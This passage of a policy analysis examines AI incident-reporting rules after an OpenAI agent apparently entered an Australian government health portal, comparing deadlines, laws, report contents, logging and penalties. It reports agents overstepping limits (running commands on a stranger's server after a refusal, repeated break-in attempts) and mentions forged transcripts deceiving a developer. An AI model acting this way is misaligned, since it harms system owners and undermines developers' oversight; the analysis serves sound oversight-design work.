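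The government had commissioned a "rapid review" in September. On November 10 it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but withheld the findings, which Albanese suggested was for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) had reported that the investigation would examine why government systems failed to detect the breach, but the government has not published any answer it found. Marles said the unpublished report shows how good Australia's cyber protections are, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that the breach came to light only because OpenAI reported it.

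The Australian Federal Police said that nobody had formally reported a crime and that it had not begun a criminal investigation. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law. No court has ruled on the question, and in September Marles said the breach raised doubts about whether the agent had broken the law.

### When should the clock start?

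A reporting deadline can start when an incident happens, when it is discovered or when it is confirmed. The table applies each starting point to the Medicare breach. The date OpenAI considered the breach confirmed is not public, so the last row uses the latest plausible date, the day of the email.

| Clock starts at | Date | 72-hour deadline | 15-day deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event | June 19 | June 22 | July 4 |
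| Discovery | August 12 | August 15 | August 27 |
| Confirmation | September 10 | September 13 | September 25 |

OpenAI would have missed both deadlines under the first two rules and met both under the third. The result in this case depends on when the reporting period starts, not on how long it lasts.

Starting the reporting clock at the event is unfair to a company that does not yet know about it, but unlike the other two options, it gives companies a reason to monitor their agents closely. If the clock starts at discovery, a company that doesn't search its transcripts never has to report anything.

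A duty to report also needs to define discovery. An automated flag can't be enough, since Anthropic's search flagged millions of transcripts to find four incidents. But if discovery means the day a security team finishes its write-up, a flagged transcript could sit in a queue for weeks before the reporting period starts. A reasonable rule would start the period when someone at the company has read enough to think an agent probably entered somebody else's system.

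Companies can reasonably argue for waiting for confirmation. A simulated network can look real in a transcript, and a false alarm wastes the recipient's time. Services Australia needed its penetration testers, who probe systems for weaknesses, to help confirm a flaw in its own server. But the company decides when it has enough confirmation. According to news coverage that a ministerial staffer cited, OpenAI promised in September to publish incidents that were "ready for disclosure" within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. The six-day period seems to start only when OpenAI calls an incident ready. Twelve business days from August 12 would have ended on August 28.

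It would be better to require a brief first notice within a short time of discovery, followed by updates. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already does this for breaches of personal data. It requires the first notice within 72 hours and allows the details to follow in phases. This approach matches the lesson Kwon drew. It would have cut most of the 29 days, but only better monitoring could have shortened the 54 days before them.

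Deadlines also need enforcing. Australian agencies have 30 days to assess whether they must report a suspected data breach. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* reports that an audit found that, between July 2019 and June 2025, Services Australia processed only 27% of its confirmed breaches within the required time.

### Would the existing rules have covered the breach?

The main reporting rules for AI developers come from the EU and two US states. The EU's AI Act imposes a duty to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, spells out similar duties for the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

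| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | What the company must keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some providers | Automatic logs, for at least six months |
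| EU code of practice | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days; 5 for a cybersecurity breach | AI Office | Incident documentation, for five years |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority | Unredacted versions of published safety documents, for five years |
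| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Much the same as California's | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Records behind published safety documents |

Article 73 would not have applied. An experimental research agent is not a high-risk system, a category that covers uses such as hiring and medical devices, and the harm occurred outside the EU. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points to a broader limitation, that only harm triggers the Article. If an agent gets into a system, or an attacker takes over an agent, the Article does not apply unless one of the listed harms follows.

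The Act's duty to report also started more than a year before its duty to keep the logs that a good report would need. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that Article 73 applies from August 2, 2026, but amendments postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others. The logging rules are among the postponed requirements, so it is doubtful how much Article 73 can achieve until they apply.

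The code of practice comes closest to imposing a duty to report, because it lists cyberattacks among the breaches that a company must report within five days. Counting from August 12, the deadline would have been August 17. But OpenAI could have argued that a breach of a statistics portal was not serious, or that the code did not cover an experimental model it never meant to sell. And the report would have gone to Brussels.

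SB 53 would not have covered the breach either. The law defines critical safety incidents as theft of or tampering with a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The agent hurt nobody, and it got around Services Australia's controls, not OpenAI's. The forged transcripts in the Hugging Face case are closer to the last category, but a company's lawyers could dispute whether they showed materially greater catastrophic risk.

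New York's definitions closely follow California's, so the result would probably be the same if the RAISE Act were already in force. Its shorter deadline may also be less strict than it looks. Governor Kathy Hochul announced it as 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident occurred. If "determines" means "confirms", a developer that takes more than 12 days to confirm an incident could report later in New York than in California.

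None of these rules requires a company to tell the organisation whose system its agent entered, so even a report made to California on time could have left Services Australia uninformed. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to notify Australia.

Australia's proposal is wider. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the review's third recommendation, that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reports of matters including "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". That would cover the Medicare breach, but "misaligned behaviour", meaning conduct the developer did not intend, could also cover an agent that ignores a formatting instruction. OpenAI has complained that the industry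 lacks a clear standard for reporting misalignment, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

A plainer rule would require companies to report when an agent enters, or tries to enter, a system without the system owner's permission. American vehicle crash reporting uses similarly concrete facts, such as whether the driving system was on and whether anyone was hurt. Companies would not have to judge catastrophic risk. The rule would also cover near misses, which the Australian review recommends that companies report, such as the failed attempts on the Institute of Health and Welfare.

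### What a report should contain

Ezell and colleagues start from the possible causes of an incident and ask what information could test each one. Some causes lie in how the developer built and trained the agent. Others lie in its situation, including its task, tools and available information. The agent may also have made what they call a cognitive error, such as misunderstanding what it saw. They conclude that investigators need activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the agent's tools.

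The method works well on the Medicare breach. The published evidence establishes only one of the causes below, the flaw in the server, and the others are hypotheses.

| Possible cause | What could test it | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewarded answers regardless of how the agent got them | Training documentation and new runs of the model | OpenAI |
| The published statistics could not answer the question | The task and the portal's public data | OpenAI and Services Australia |
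| The server accepted commands from a public page | The portal's code and settings | Services Australia |
| The agent took a refusal for a technical fault | Its reasoning just after the refusal | OpenAI |

OpenAI's email reasonably put the server flaw first, since that was the cause Services Australia could fix. But repairing the flaw alone does not show whether the same agent would try to breach another site.

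Ezell and colleagues distinguish information that belongs in a report from information that a company should keep and give to investigators on request. The distinction is useful because a first notice has to be short. A company could send one page within days, as long as it also preserves the full transcript.

Pustozerova and colleagues consulted 23 experts about incidents in which somebody attacks an agent, for instance by planting instructions in a document it reads. They suggest that their description of the agent could also serve when the agent does the damage, and they mention the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. They want a report to follow the agent's whole trajectory, from its first instruction to the incident. One question and one answer may be enough to explain a chatbot's mistake, but an agent's mistake can depend on a web page it read a hundred steps earlier.

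Their list therefore includes the agent's messages, its reasoning, everything the model could read at each point, every change to its memory, the identity and permissions behind each tool call, and any messages between agents. For both tools and autonomy, they ask what the design allowed and what happened in practice. OpenAI's models were supposed to answer questions from published statistics, but in practice one model could run commands on a stranger's server. A report that gave only the intended use would leave out the incident.

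The trajectory also covers more than one victim. A report written for Services Australia alone could leave out the agent's earlier failed attempt at the Institute of Health and Welfare, which is good evidence that it kept looking for a way in.

A complete record can still be hard to interpret. Pustozerova and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between low-level events, such as a click on part of a web page, and what those events mean, such as a user approving a purchase. Whoever summarizes the events can misinterpret them, so investigators should be able to trace the summary back to the original entry.

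### Fuller logs against privacy and trade secrets

Logs detailed enough to explain an incident will also contain things that should stay private. They may include customers' requests, passwords that an agent came across and details of how a company trains its models. The GDPR requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need. Storing and searching logs also costs money. OpenAI said its review covered around 50 petabytes of data and cost more than $500,000 a day.

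The privacy objection is strongest for conversations with customers and weaker here. The Medicare agent was working on a task that OpenAI had set, so no customer's request was involved, though its transcript could still contain other people's data. A law could sensibly require companies to keep records of internal training and testing longer than records of customer use.

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is probably too short. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker can compromise an agent gradually, and that the logs of the first steps may be gone before anybody notices. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in under two months, so logs kept for six months would still have existed. But Anthropic took about seven months to discover its January break-in, and a company that kept logs only for the minimum period would have deleted the transcript by then.

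Protecting trade secrets is a better reason to restrict who reads the logs than to delete them. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest giving different levels of detail to the public, to engineers who need to reproduce an incident, and to courts. They also warn that a competitor could attack a company's agent just to force the company to publish a revealing report.

To protect privacy, they recommend that standard reports avoid free text and use categories broad enough for several incidents to fall into each. This would make reports easier to compare, but it could hide whatever is unusual about an incident, which is often what investigators need. If Cruise's crash report had included a box for "the vehicle moved after the impact", whoever filled it in would have had to disclose the movement or lie. But nobody can predict everything that a form should ask about, so a confidential report should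 keep a narrative even if the public version leaves it out.

### Penalties and candour

OpenAI found the Medicare breach through a voluntary search and reported it without being legally required to. It then faced a public rebuke from the prime minister, a parliamentary hearing and calls for prosecution. Another company might conclude that it is safer not to search.

The incentive is simple to write down. Let C be what it costs a company to report an incident, in penalties and bad publicity. If it stays silent, outsiders uncover the incident with probability q, and the company then pays P. A company that cared only about money would report if

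C < q × P

If outsiders would uncover one hidden incident in ten, the penalty for hiding an incident has to be more than ten times the loss from reporting it. Kwon's admission suggests that outsiders were unlikely to uncover the Medicare breach. If that penalty is the only incentive to report honestly, it therefore has to be large. Penalizing those who report as much as those who don't can make matters worse, because it increases the loss from reporting.

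Australia is considering harsher penalties for AI companies and some protection for disclosures. The review recommends exploring a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company develops a model that does harm and "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". AI researcher Toby Walsh, in a Guardian quote republished by Bot Mutiny, wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable because he thinks it is almost impossible to fine such wealthy companies enough. The review also suggests protecting disclosures by developers and others, based on existing rules that limit how the government can use what companies tell it about cyber attacks. According to HeadTopics, companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties.

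These aims can coexist, as Pustozerova and colleagues show with an example from European aviation. Airlines and their staff must report certain occurrences. The law combines this duty with a "just culture", which spares people punishment for honest mistakes but not for gross negligence, and removes names from the reports. The comparison is imperfect because a pilot who reports a mistake is an employee, while an AI company that reports one may have billions of dollars in revenue at stake. Still, neither should be worse off for reporting promptly.

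The protection should cover only the report. A company that ignored warnings for months should still face the consequences, however good its eventual report is. A false or deliberately incomplete report should get no protection. Otherwise, a company could do what Cruise did and report on time but leave out the worst part.

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian committee that they would welcome mandatory reporting. This commits them to little while the trigger, the deadline and the penalties are still undecided. Anthropic's Dave Orr went further, saying the company would already notify Australian authorities within days of detecting misaligned activity. Outsiders can check that promise when the next incident becomes public. Albanese plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

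### Who should investigate?

Even an honest report is the company's own account, so somebody has to check it. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) records complaints about the limits OpenAI set on METR's investigation. Some people want a permanent investigation body modelled on the NTSB.

The Medicare case is another argument for such a body, because the government was also an interested party. Services Australia had missed the intrusion, left OpenAI's email unread for a day and a half and rated the incident low-impact. According to Bot Mutiny, it then helped carry out the rapid review. The public knows about the nine days only because a senator, Fatima Payman, asked for the documents. An investigator independent of both OpenAI and the agency could have examined the delay on each side.

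Australia's plans do not go that far. Albanese has promised a regulator that can impose significant penalties, and the country's AI Safety Institute would assess models. Engineers will probably tell less to a regulator with the power to punish than to an investigator whose findings carry no penalty, and the regulator may be reluctant to criticise its own rules. The Australian Computer Society, which publishes Information Age, wants the government to set skill requirements for people who investigate serious AI incidents. Its chief executive, Prins Ralson, asked where those people were in the plan. His question is fair because few people outside the AI companies have read a long agent transcript, though the society represents technology workers and would gain from such requirements.

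The strongest objection to a national investigation body is that it might not be able to obtain evidence held abroad. The damaged server was in Australia, but OpenAI, which had the transcript, was in San Francisco. Aviation handles this problem through Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention. The country where an accident happens normally leads the investigation, and the countries that designed and built the aircraft can send representatives. AI developers and governments have no equivalent agreement, so an Australian investigator would probably still depend on OpenAI to hand over the agent's full transcript voluntarily.
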